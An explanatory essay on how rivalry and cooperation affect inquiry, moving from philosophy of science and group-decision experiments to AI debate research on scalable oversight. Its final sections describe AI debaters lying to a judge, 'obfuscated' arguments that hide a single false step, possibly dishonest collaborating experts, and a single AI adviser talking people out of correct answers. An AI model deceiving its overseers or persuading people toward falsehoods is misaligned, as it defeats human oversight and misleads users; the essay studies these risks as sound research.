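Longino's equality norm concerns assumptions that nobody criticises because everybody in the field shares them. She discusses anthropologists who took chipped stones as evidence that hunting by men had driven human evolution. The stones seemed to fit this story until other researchers, many of them women, pointed out that women could have used them to gather and prepare plants. The stones could not settle the matter, because each side needed further assumptions to interpret them. Scientists can therefore share a blind spot, as Dewey thought Republicans and Democrats did in 1931, and testing will not reveal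 it until somebody proposes an alternative.

### Ten scientists and two methods

If progress needs people who pursue unpopular ideas, it may be a mistake for every scientist to work on the idea that looks best. The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). A small example based on his approach shows how the argument works.

Ten scientists want to discover the structure of a molecule. They have two methods, only one of which can be right. If *n* scientists use the more promising method, it succeeds with probability 0.6*n*/(*n* + 1). If *m* scientists use the other, it succeeds with probability 0.4*m*/(*m* + 1). Each extra person helps less than the one before. With one scientist, a method has half the chance of success it would have with unlimited scientists. With two it has two-thirds, and with ten about 91%.

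If all ten scientists use the better method, they succeed with probability 0.6 × 10/11, or about 0.55. If six use it and four use the other, the methods succeed with probabilities 0.51 and 0.32. Only one method can be right, so the total probability of success is the sum, 0.83. No other split gives a higher total. Yet if each scientist considers only which method is more likely to be right, all ten will choose the better one.

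Now suppose that the scientists care about credit, and that those who use the successful method share it equally. With all ten on the first method, each can expect 0.6/11 of the credit, or about 0.05. A scientist who moved alone to the neglected method would expect 0.4/2, or 0.20, and so has a reason to move. Others follow until six remain on the first method, expecting 0.086 each, and four are on the second, expecting 0.080 each. This is the division that a wise director would have chosen, though each scientist was only seeking credit. Nobody gains by moving after that, since a seventh scientist on the first method would expect only 0.075, and a fifth on the second only 0.067.

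Self-interest doesn't always work so well. If the two numbers are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the best split is eight scientists on the first method and two on the second, which succeeds with probability 0.87. But a scientist who is alone on the second method expects a credit of 0.05, and would expect 0.08 by joining the other nine. All ten therefore end up on the first method, with a success probability of 0.82. Sharing credit in this way gives scientists too little reason to work on a method that is unlikely to succeed, so someone else, perhaps a public funder, would have to pay for that work. The example also assumes that the scientists know each method's prospects, but in practice they often disagree about them.

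Political parties also keep rival ideas alive, so one could defend them on the same grounds. But the scientists in the example move to where an extra person would help most, and they earn credit only if their method works. A party chooses its position largely to win votes, and it may win them with a policy that fails.

### Agreeing too soon

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher who models scientific communities on a computer, found that sharing results quickly can harm scientific inquiry. In his models, scientists choose between two methods, use whichever seems better so far, and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Communities in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed faster than sparsely connected ones, but they agreed on the worse method more often.

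Suppose the standard treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows this yet. A clinic tries the new treatment on five patients. There is a 32% chance that two or fewer recover, which would make the new treatment look worse than the standard one. If every other clinic hears that result and believes it, they all stay with the standard treatment, and nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake.

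If three clinics each try the new treatment on five patients before hearing from one another, the chance that all three are discouraged is about 3%. If they pooled their fifteen patients and made one decision, the chance of a discouraging total would be 21%, so the low risk in the first case isn't due only to treating more patients. Separate decisions make it much more likely that at least one clinic will continue, and its later results can persuade the rest. Meanwhile, some patients at other clinics keep receiving the worse treatment.

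Zollman (2010) uses ulcers as his example. Some doctors had suspected bacteria long before Warren did. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than a thousand patients, found no bacteria, and concluded that earlier observers had seen contamination. His study was large and widely read among specialists, and research on the idea largely stopped for a quarter of a century. But Palmer had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. If fewer people had believed him, somebody might have tried the silver stain sooner.

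Stubborn scientists can protect a community from this because they keep working on an idea after one bad result. But Zollman also found that stubbornness and poor communication together can prevent people from ever agreeing. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) limited his result further, finding in later models that sparse communication helps mainly when the question is hard, because there are few researchers, the samples are small, or the methods differ only slightly. On easier questions, people who share everything do just as well and finish sooner.

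### A proof that settled the mathematics but not the credit

Mathematicians can now check some results almost automatically, and a recent case involving the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows what they can still disagree about afterwards. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

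On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found such a blow-up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the company had its proof checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The same day the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described a related result by Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster. They had proved blow-up for several other fluid equations, with proofs also checked in Lean, and had published far earlier than planned because of outside events.

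A dispute over credit began at once. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*. OpenAI denied having seen the work and said that the questions Buckmaster had asked its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, also reported that the company denied any ties to other research.

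Anyone with the file could run the check on OpenAI's theorem, so nobody had to trust the company to accept it. The argument about credit was over who had heard what, and when, and the evidence for that was in private conversations and company records. People who could agree about an extremely difficult proof were therefore left trading accusations and denials about a much simpler question. This fits Merton's account, in which credit is the only thing that discoverers own. Newton and Leibniz did not seriously disagree about whether the calculus worked, but Newton, as president of the Royal Society, secretly drafted the report that declared him its first inventor.

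A computer check also leaves open whether a theorem answers the question people cared about. OpenAI's proof concerned a fluid under a smooth outside force. Howlett (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the fluid can blow up with no outside force, as Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Their proof spared mathematicians what could have been years of argument about the spirit of the problem.

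Their September proof built up a solution by adding one small, rapidly varying correction after another. For the November proof, they instead computed an approximate solution numerically, then proved that an exact one lies close to it. Another group had been pursuing a numerical approach to the related Euler equations, and Tao (2026) noted in September that the group had found a promising candidate but no proof. Mathematics gained from having people work on both approaches, much as Kitcher's argument predicts, although in this case both produced results.

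Mathematicians may also agree that a theorem is true well before they have learned much from it. Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid calculations work, so the chief value of a solution lay in the ideas that mathematicians would develop while working towards it. In November Tao wrote that the strategy of the new Navier–Stokes proof was broadly clear, but that the proof still needed a professionally written version.

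### What scientists' rivalry depends on, and where inquiry fails

Scientific disputes differ from party debate in whom the participants have to convince, not in their motives. Mitroff's moon scientists were as attached to their theories as many politicians are to their programmes, and the scientists in Kitcher's argument can be entirely selfish. But scientists get credit from other specialists, many of them rivals, who can repeat the work and have something to gain by finding a mistake in it. Politicians get power from voters, most of whom cannot check the claims they hear, and do not need to convince any of their opponents. Scientists can also advance their careers by changing sides. A gastroenterologist who gave up the acid theory in 1985 could build a career on studying the bacterium, whereas a politician who gives up the party's main policy may soon lose their job.

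These advantages disappear when nobody can carry out a decisive test. Economists in 1931 could not run the Depression again with federal relief to see whether fewer people went hungry. They could compare states or countries, but these differed in many other ways, and each school could explain away an unfavorable comparison by pointing to one of those differences. The standards that rival scientists share may then be too weak to show that either side is wrong, and their dispute can last as long as one between political parties.

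Organised inquiry also fails when nobody runs a test that could be done. In the 1980s, acid-reducing drugs were among the world's best-selling medicines, and many patients took them for years. The companies that sold them had little reason to pay for trials of a short course of cheap antibiotics. Sceptical rivals run some of the missing tests, but the psychology studies show how many they don't run. Even a successful inquiry may be too slow. Fifteen years passed between Warren's first observation and the American panel's recommendation, and governments often have to decide much sooner.

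Agreement among specialists doesn't automatically settle a question in public either. Three years after the panel's recommendation, a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that most Americans still blamed ulcers on stress. Few of them could examine a stomach sample, so they had to decide whom to believe, much as voters do when they listen to two parties. People who accepted the evidence about the bacterium could still disagree about whether a health service should test everyone for it or spend the money on something else.

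## Experiments with human groups told to argue or to agree

Since the 1970s, researchers have told some small groups to argue and others to agree, then compared their decisions. The participants have mostly been students and managers. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for the dispute about ulcers, because they can't rerun it with less rivalry between the doctors to see how much the rivalry contributed. One of the procedures they tested in groups began as a philosopher's attempt to turn Hegel's dialectic into instructions that a planner could follow.

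### Two stories from the same data

C. West Churchman, a philosopher who taught in Berkeley's business school, wanted to know how to design a system for producing knowledge, and he took his designs from earlier philosophers. He published them in *The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971), but had already worked out the Hegelian design in *Hegelian Inquiring System* (1966), for a project funded by NASA.

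Churchman named another design after John Locke. Members of a Lockean community record what they observe and build on whatever they all accept. According to Courtney, Croasdell and Paradice (1998), in *Inquiring Organizations*, agreement is the community's only guarantee that its results are sound. Churchman objected that agreement is just a convention if nothing controls it.

In the Hegelian design, a planner starts from a plan instead of from the data, and asks what would have to be true for that plan to be the best one. An opponent does the same for a rival plan, using the same data. Suppose a warehouse's records show that each emergency order cost $500. If the company can't change its suppliers' terms or its customers' habits, the records are a reason to keep more stock. If it could take over a supplier, or reward customers for ordering at regular times, the same records show how much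 it is wasting by not doing so.

Churchman also wrote the design as a formula. Let *C*(*A*, *W*) be how strongly the data support plan *A* when read through a set of assumptions *W*. The planner looks for the *W* that makes *C*(*A*, *W*) as large as possible. The opponent finds the most favourable assumptions for every other plan and defends the plan with the highest score. If the best scores are 0.7 for taking over the supplier and 0.3 for doing nothing, the opponent must argue for the takeover. Churchman calls this opposing plan the "deadliest enemy" of the planner's plan, and it is usually a specific alternative rather than a simple denial. His example is the Republican Party as the enemy of the Democratic Party.

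A third person then looks for wider assumptions that make both plans unimportant and strongly support a new one. Churchman compares this person to a mother who takes her sons to the playground when they are fighting over a toy.

Churchman had serious doubts about the design. He admitted that he had not said how to measure support, and saw no reason why there should be exactly two sides. The third person "stalks on stage unannounced", and may be wrong too, since a wide view can be a silly one, such as blaming an international dispute on hidden forces from other planets. Churchman also worried about time, because citizens have to vote on dozens of issues that would each take a lifetime to understand. He asked whether, in the little time they have, they would learn more from one story that the experts agree on or from two opposed stories, and said that people were far from being able to answer.

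### Mason's procedure and its rival

In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, Mason (1969) turned the design into a procedure for companies. He thought a good planning method should expose a plan's assumptions so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest better ones.

The procedure, now called dialectical inquiry, begins with the company's existing plan and the data behind it. The planners work out which assumptions would make this plan the best choice, then draw up a credible counterplan that rests on opposed assumptions. Advocates for each plan go through the same data item by item in front of the managers, explaining how each item supports their side. The managers then write their own list of assumptions and make a plan from it.

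The managers have the same role as Mill's bystander. *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems* states that people can understand an issue only by watching the strongest possible debate about it, a version of the principle that Mill might have found too strong.

Mason tried the procedure at RMK Abrasives and reported that it revealed assumptions in the company's planning, which meets his first requirement. But one company's experience could not show whether the managers made a better decision than they would have after an ordinary meeting.

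The main rival to dialectical inquiry is devil's advocacy, named after the Catholic official who argued against making a candidate a saint. A devil's advocate attacks the plan but doesn't have to offer another. When experiments gave unfavourable results, Ian Mitroff and Mason replied that planning largely can't be studied through traditional experiments. Cosier (1981), in *Further Thoughts on Dialectical Inquiry*, defended controlled experiments on such methods. Cosier suspected that the benefits of dialectical inquiry came from examining assumptions, which a critic can prompt without offering a counterplan.

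Both sides had a point. Cosier's early experiments left out debate, the central part of Mason's procedure, because participants made financial predictions alone. But Mitroff and Mason's own studies in companies did not compare dialectical inquiry with another method. Managers who praise a procedure after two days of hard thinking about their business may have benefited from the thinking rather than the procedure.

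### Better decisions and less contented groups

In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan ran a fairer comparison. They put business students into groups of four, gave them a company's problem to study, and asked for recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

The dialectical inquiry groups split into pairs. The second pair had to find plausible assumptions that contradicted the first pair's and base different recommendations on them. The pairs then debated until they agreed on a set of assumptions. In the devil's advocacy groups, the second pair only criticised the first pair's proposal, and the first pair revised it until both pairs could accept it. The consensus groups discussed the problem freely and looked for a solution everyone could support.

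Expert judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of both kinds of arguing group as better than those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, but not better recommendations. This advantage is not very surprising, since dialectical inquiry makes people spend much of their time on assumptions.

Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together, and more willing to accept the group's decision. Managers have to carry out a plan as well as choose it, so a slightly worse plan that they support might work better in practice. The experiment did not test this, because it ended before anyone had to carry out a plan.

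*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers who were rising quickly. The arguing groups again made better decisions but accepted them less readily, and groups improved with practice. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with that of its own members. Groups that used either form of argument produced better work than their average member had, but the four-person consensus groups showed no significant improvement.

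Expert ratings are a weak measure of a plan's quality because judges may prefer a plan that looks thorough. Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, avoided this problem by having undergraduates, business students and managers run firms in a computer game that calculated their return on investment. Overall, dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus there too. So did a variation called dialectical exchange, in which each side argues for the other side's recommendations, and the people who used it felt much less conflict. The calculated return is more objective than an expert's opinion, but its value as a measure depends on how well the game's designers understood business.

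### Which kind of argument helps

In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's plan alone. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear, and neither form of argument was reliably better than the other. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) describe his result as one about individuals who did or did not hear from a devil's advocate, so it is mainly evidence that people make better judgments about a plan after hearing criticism of it. It does not show that argument is better than joint inquiry, because the people who had only an expert's plan had nobody to cooperate with.

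In a later experiment with groups, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk found that devil's advocacy groups considered more options than dialectical inquiry groups and chose better ones. This is probably because people given two finished plans tend to choose between them, while people who hear one plan criticized have to think of an alternative. Dewey had a similar complaint about political discussion.

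Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of these procedures in the fifty years after Mason's. The results favour dialectical inquiry in real organisations and devil's advocacy in experiments. Fjermestad points out that the organisations had leaders and the experimental groups did not. A leader who listens to both sides and then decides is closer to Mason's idea than four students who have to debate and decide at the same time. Another possible explanation is that many of the studies in organisations had no comparison groups, which may have made dialectical inquiry look better than it was.

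These experiments don't show that groups benefit from more conflict in general. De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of ordinary teams and found that teams that disagreed more about the work performed worse. The correlation was −0.23, almost the same as for personal quarrels (−0.22). Teams may argue because they are failing, so the correlation does not prove that arguing made them perform worse. A larger meta-analysis by Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn (2012) found an average correlation close to zero for disagreement about the work, with better results where the disagreement had not become personal. An assigned devil's advocate may help partly because everyone knows the criticism is part of the job.

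### Pretended and real dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks criticism is less useful when a group knows that the critic was assigned to disagree. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with people they had assigned to argue the same position. In one version the others knew that the assigned advocate held the position anyway, in another they knew that the advocate rejected it, and in a third they did not know the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three assigned advocates.

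In the first version, the advocate believed the position they argued, but the role still weakened the effect. Listeners may see little to gain from thinking hard about their answers if they expect someone with an assigned role to keep objecting regardless. In another experiment published that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) calls devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry "pretend dissent", which appeals to people who want the benefits of dissent without the dislike it causes.

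Pretended dissent can still be better than none. Roberto (2012) and two colleagues gave groups a mystery to solve, and told one member of some groups to question assumptions and encourage the others to think differently. These groups did much better than groups without such a member. This result is compatible with Nemeth's, because Nemeth compared pretended dissent with real dissent rather than with ordinary discussion.

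Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) tested real and assigned disagreement together. Groups of three made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. People in this situation often put more and more money into a choice that has gone badly. Groups did this less when their members had really disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role may have let people with a real objection keep raising it.

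### Problems with a right answer

A group's success is easier to measure when the problem has a correct answer. Psychologists often use problems called hidden profiles, in which each person's information points to the wrong choice and only the group's combined information points to the right one.

Suppose three people are choosing between two candidates for a job. All three know Bob's four strengths. Ann has six strengths, but each person knows only two of them, and no two people know the same ones. Each sees four points for Bob and two for Ann, and arrives at the meeting favouring Bob. If they begin by asking which candidate each prefers, they will find that they agree, and may never learn that Ann is the stronger candidate.

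In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a task of this type with four candidates. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed found the right candidate more often, even when every member was initially wrong, and more often still when one member already favoured the right candidate.

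Here, people with conflicting wrong opinions sometimes reached the right one, although Dewey denied that a conflict of opinions could bring out a truth that neither side had brought to it. The researchers had given the group all the necessary facts, and disagreement gave its members a reason to talk about them for longer and with less bias towards their first choice. If nobody in the group had known about Ann's other strengths, disagreement could not have revealed them.

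Reasoning puzzles are a purer test of argument, because everybody has all the information from the start. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, by Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), uses puzzles like this one. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they do not know whether Linda is married.

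Trouche and colleagues gave people who had answered such puzzles an argument for a different answer. Many people who had been wrong changed their minds when the argument was sound, but almost nobody who had been right switched to a wrong answer. The arguments did not show how confident their writers were. When people discussed the problems in groups, differences in confidence did not fully explain who persuaded whom.

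Discussion can greatly improve a group's performance. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) used a well-known puzzle about which cards someone must turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of people solved it alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six, though both percentages are rough because the study had only 32 individuals and 20 groups. If each member had a 9% chance of finding the answer and anyone who found it convinced the rest, 38% of groups of five (1 − 0.91⁵) and 43% of groups of six would succeed. The groups did much better, which suggests that some of them worked out in discussion what none of their members would have found alone. If five people had voted without talking, a majority would have been correct less than 1% of the time, since Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter when voters are usually wrong.

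These are some of the best results for argument, but they depend on puzzles whose answers, once explained, a listener can check step by step without outside information. The people who talked to persuasive AI models could not check claims about policy this way, and neither can voters who hear that relief destroys the will to work. The more a dispute depends on facts that listeners can't check, or on what they value, the less we can infer from a group's success with puzzles about how the dispute will go.

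### Arguing inside a group that wants the same thing

Hardly anyone in these experiments stood to gain from winning an argument. In Simko's business game, both sides of a debate belonged to the same firm and earned the same return, so a member who defeated a good plan lost money along with everyone else. The students who wrote recommendations for a judge and the people who solved puzzles also had to give one answer as a group.

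A devil's advocate in such a group has no reason to hide a fact that supports the plan or to repeat an objection that someone has answered. The role ends with the meeting, and the others can use the criticism to improve their proposal. By contrast, an opposition party that helps the government fix an unpopular policy may lose the next election as a result. It also has to persuade voters, who never work with both parties on a joint answer. The law students in Lind's experiment were closer to politicians because their pay depended partly on the verdict, and they slanted the evidence heavily.

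Like party members, Nemeth's sincere dissenters believed what they said. But they could change their minds without losing an office or disappointing supporters, and their listeners were free to agree with them. Many politicians have a sincere belief, a large reward for winning, and the power to withhold evidence, but nobody in these experiments had all three.

For the same reason, governments could copy the procedures more easily inside a ministry than in an election. A minister might ask two officials to prepare opposing plans for unemployment relief from the same figures, and hear them argue before deciding. This would be very close to what Mason proposed, as long as both officials kept their jobs whichever plan the minister chose.

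## Experiments with AI advocates and collaborators

AI models allow a more direct comparison of debate and cooperative inquiry than human groups do. People who have argued about a question can't then work through it together as if the argument had never happened, so researchers give different procedures to different groups and hope that the groups are otherwise alike. With AI models, researchers can put the same question to the same two models twice, telling them to argue the first time and to cooperate the second, and nothing from the first attempt carries over. If the question has a known answer, the researchers can count how often each method leads a judge to it.

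Politicians have reasons to be stubborn that largely don't apply to the models or to most of the human participants, so these experiments mainly show how arguing and cooperating affect the information a judge receives.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, asked how people could judge the answers of an AI system that knows far more than they do. They proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner based on which system said the most useful true things. The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is right, systems that train by playing the game many times should learn that being honest is the way to win.

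In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge has to follow only one line of argument instead of considering everything that matters about the two places. If Alice changed her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn from each other.

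A short debate can settle a question that the judge could not work through alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 26. At least one figure must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about seven steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For the first trillion numbers, this would take about 40 steps.

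Irving and colleagues express this result in terms of classes of computational problems. A judge who can only check a finished solution is limited to the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The rules account for part of this improvement, because the liar had to name a false digit in advance and the judge then compared two digits instead of ten. In a version where the judge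 could name any digit and the liar won whenever the judge was wrong, the honest debater still won 74.4% of the time. The debaters could hide pixels but could not fake them, so the evidence was verifiable in the same sense as in the economists' models of courts.

### Lies that nobody can find

The method of halving works only if Bob knows which half of Alice's claim is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a case in which he doesn't. Alice splits a question into many smaller ones and answers all but one correctly, in such a way that neither debater can feasibly work out which answer is wrong. Bob may be sure that her conclusion is false but unable to identify the error.

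A judge can't easily make up for this by checking steps at random. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 100 of them has a 10% chance of finding it. Judges also make mistakes. One who wrongly faults a sound step 1% of the time, and rejects an argument at the first fault, would reject a sound argument 63% of the time after 100 checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a person who questions a single AI model. It shows that a series of small checks can be reliable when one check of the whole argument is not, if each small check is sufficiently easier.

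Theorists have tried to fix problems with the debate game. The 2018 version assumed that an honest debater could do an astronomical amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount, even against a dishonest side that can do far more. In prover-estimator debate, the second debater estimates how likely each of the smaller answers is to be right, instead of having to find the false one.

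These results are about ideal debaters and judges. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear or fail to follow the debate, and said that only experiments could show whether the method works in practice.

### Two experts look for a crux

In July 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues published *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, which directly compares argument with cooperation. They had pairs of AI models answer very hard multiple-choice questions, many of them in graduate-level science, and kept 620 questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. One pair of experts was OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). The other was two Chinese models from 2025, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which could answer only about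 20% of the questions without help.

In the debates, each expert defended its original answer for five rounds. In the cooperative procedure, which Jiang and colleagues call disagreement resolution, both experts were asked to find the right answer and could change their answers. At each turn, an expert read the other's reasoning, listed every point where they disagreed, and said whose argument was stronger on each. It then kept its answer or adopted the other's. The exchange ended when the experts agreed or after five turns, and the judge then gave a verdict. For comparison, judges also read advice that the two experts had written without seeing each other's arguments.

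The experts list their conflicts to find the crux, the premise, step or question that a disagreement depends on. Two engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is safe may find they agree about everything except how much weight one kind of bolt can bear, which they can then test. Jiang and colleagues adapted the idea from "double crux", a technique for disagreements between people.

One example asks for a way to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and then asks which of five numbers appears along the way. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the answer is 3/7. Claude found it. GPT-4o chose 6, because 3 + 3 = 6, but the calculation it offered, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out a 7. The crux is whether a solution has to use all four numbers. In the first turn, each expert decided the other was right, so they swapped answers and still disagreed. In the second turn, they changed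 back. In the third turn, Claude noticed the missing 7. GPT-4o adopted 3/7 in the same turn, before it could have read the objection. Both experts ended up with the right answer, but not because they had found the crux.

Jiang and colleagues found that, averaged over all twelve combinations of experts, judges and question sets, the judges were right 62.1% of the time after collaboration, 57.0% after separate advice and 49.2% after debate. Since one of the two experts was always right, choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Collaboration did better than debate in ten of the twelve combinations. Debate did worse than separate advice in eight, so five rounds of argument seem to have confused these judges more often than helped them.

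None of the three methods did as well as ignoring the arguments and always trusting the better expert of the pair, which would have scored 64.6%. But the judge would need to know which expert was better, and a public choosing between two economists may not know. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a sample in which each expert was right about half the time, so this rule would score only 50%. In that sample, judges averaged about 59% after collaboration and 42% after debate. Collaboration therefore gave judges something they could not have learned from the experts' past records.

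### Agreement on the wrong answer

Collaboration failed mainly because the experts agreed too readily. They agreed in 98% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in all but two of 607. Since judges were right only about 62% of the time, the experts must have agreed on a wrong answer in more than a third of cases. Churchman saw this danger in communities where only agreement guarantees the results.

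On the hardest set of questions, Claude alone was right in 64% of its disagreements with GPT-4o. After the two collaborated, the judges were right only about 38% of the time, so Claude must often have given up a correct answer. The experts' stated confidence did little to reveal this, because they usually reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its turns, which looks more like indecision than learning.

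Politeness probably did not cause the models' false agreements. Jiang and colleagues tested this on one set of questions by telling an expert either to please the other or to resist agreement, and accuracy stayed between 66.7% and 68.3% whatever they told it. The experts may have been unable to tell a good argument from a bad one on questions this hard.

### How good the judge has to be

Jiang and colleagues explain their results with a formula. Let *q* be the probability that a judge who faces two conflicting answers picks the right one. After a debate the answers always conflict, so the judge succeeds with probability *q*. After collaboration, the judge accepts whatever the experts agree on and has to choose only when they fail to agree. Slightly simplified, the probability of success is then

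P(true agreement) + *q* × P(no agreement).

Suppose the experts agree on the truth 62% of the time, agree on a falsehood 35% of the time, and fail to agree 3% of the time. A weak judge with *q* = 0.55 succeeds with probability 0.62 + 0.55 × 0.03, or about 0.64, after collaboration, compared with 0.55 after debate. A better judge with *q* = 0.75 also succeeds with probability of about 0.64 after collaboration, compared with 0.75 after debate. The extra skill raises the judge's success rate by 20 percentage points after debate and by less than one after collaboration. The two methods do equally well when *q* is about 0.64.

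The experiment showed a similar reversal. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4, a model from 2023, as a third judge of the debates between GPT-4o and Claude, and ranked the three judges by how well they answered each set of questions alone. Collaboration scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judge, but debate scored 3.7 and 2.8 points higher with the two stronger ones. All three judges are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the comparison doesn't show how either method would work with a very good judge.

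The formula also assumes that the experts follow their instructions and reason in good faith. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a dishonest expert would harm both methods in much the same way, but they did not test this, and there is reason to doubt it. A debater's job is to expose an opponent's lies, while a collaborator may be eager to agree with a dishonest partner. Irving and colleagues designed debate for a judge who can't assume that the experts are honest, so this experiment compares the methods under conditions that favour cooperation.

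### People as judges

People have gained more from debate than these small AI judges did. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played all the debaters and advisers and had access to relevant sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single adviser, who argued for the false answer about half the time.

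This is a fairer test of Mill's hope than the experiments on AI persuasion, in which nobody answered the persuader. When a lone adviser argued for a false answer to people who had started with the right one, about half of them changed their minds. Hearing an opponent as well made people much less likely to give up a correct answer. Among those who started out right but unsure, 41% abandoned the correct answer after hearing one adviser, compared with 12% after a debate. Among those who started out right and confident, the figures were 27% and 13%.

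Debate made both groups of participants about 7 percentage points more accurate. The lone adviser made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics slightly more accurate. The mainstream group was therefore 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a conversation with one adviser. For the sceptics, the difference was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Many people already had firm opinions about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) instead used topics that most people know little about, and collected 507 judgements from human participants. In one case, participants had to decide whether the United States restricted an existing market when it banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had only paid for research into such flights and then given up. Claude Opus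 4.5, a model from late 2025, argued both sides.

Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy on the question debated rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Among the 80 people who questioned a single advocate, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

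The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so its score would have risen somewhat if people had just guessed again. But guessing again would have turned more than four right answers into wrong ones. A more serious weakness is that, in samples of this size, chance could explain the gap between the two groups' final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%. The case that debate works better than a single advocate is therefore stronger when this experiment is considered alongside that of Rahman and colleagues.

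Carro and colleagues also grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into simulated panels of three. The majority was right in 62.5% of the panels, and in 65.3% when more confident people had more weight. In the experiments that supplied the answers, about 59% of people were right after the debate. By Condorcet's theorem, three independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time.

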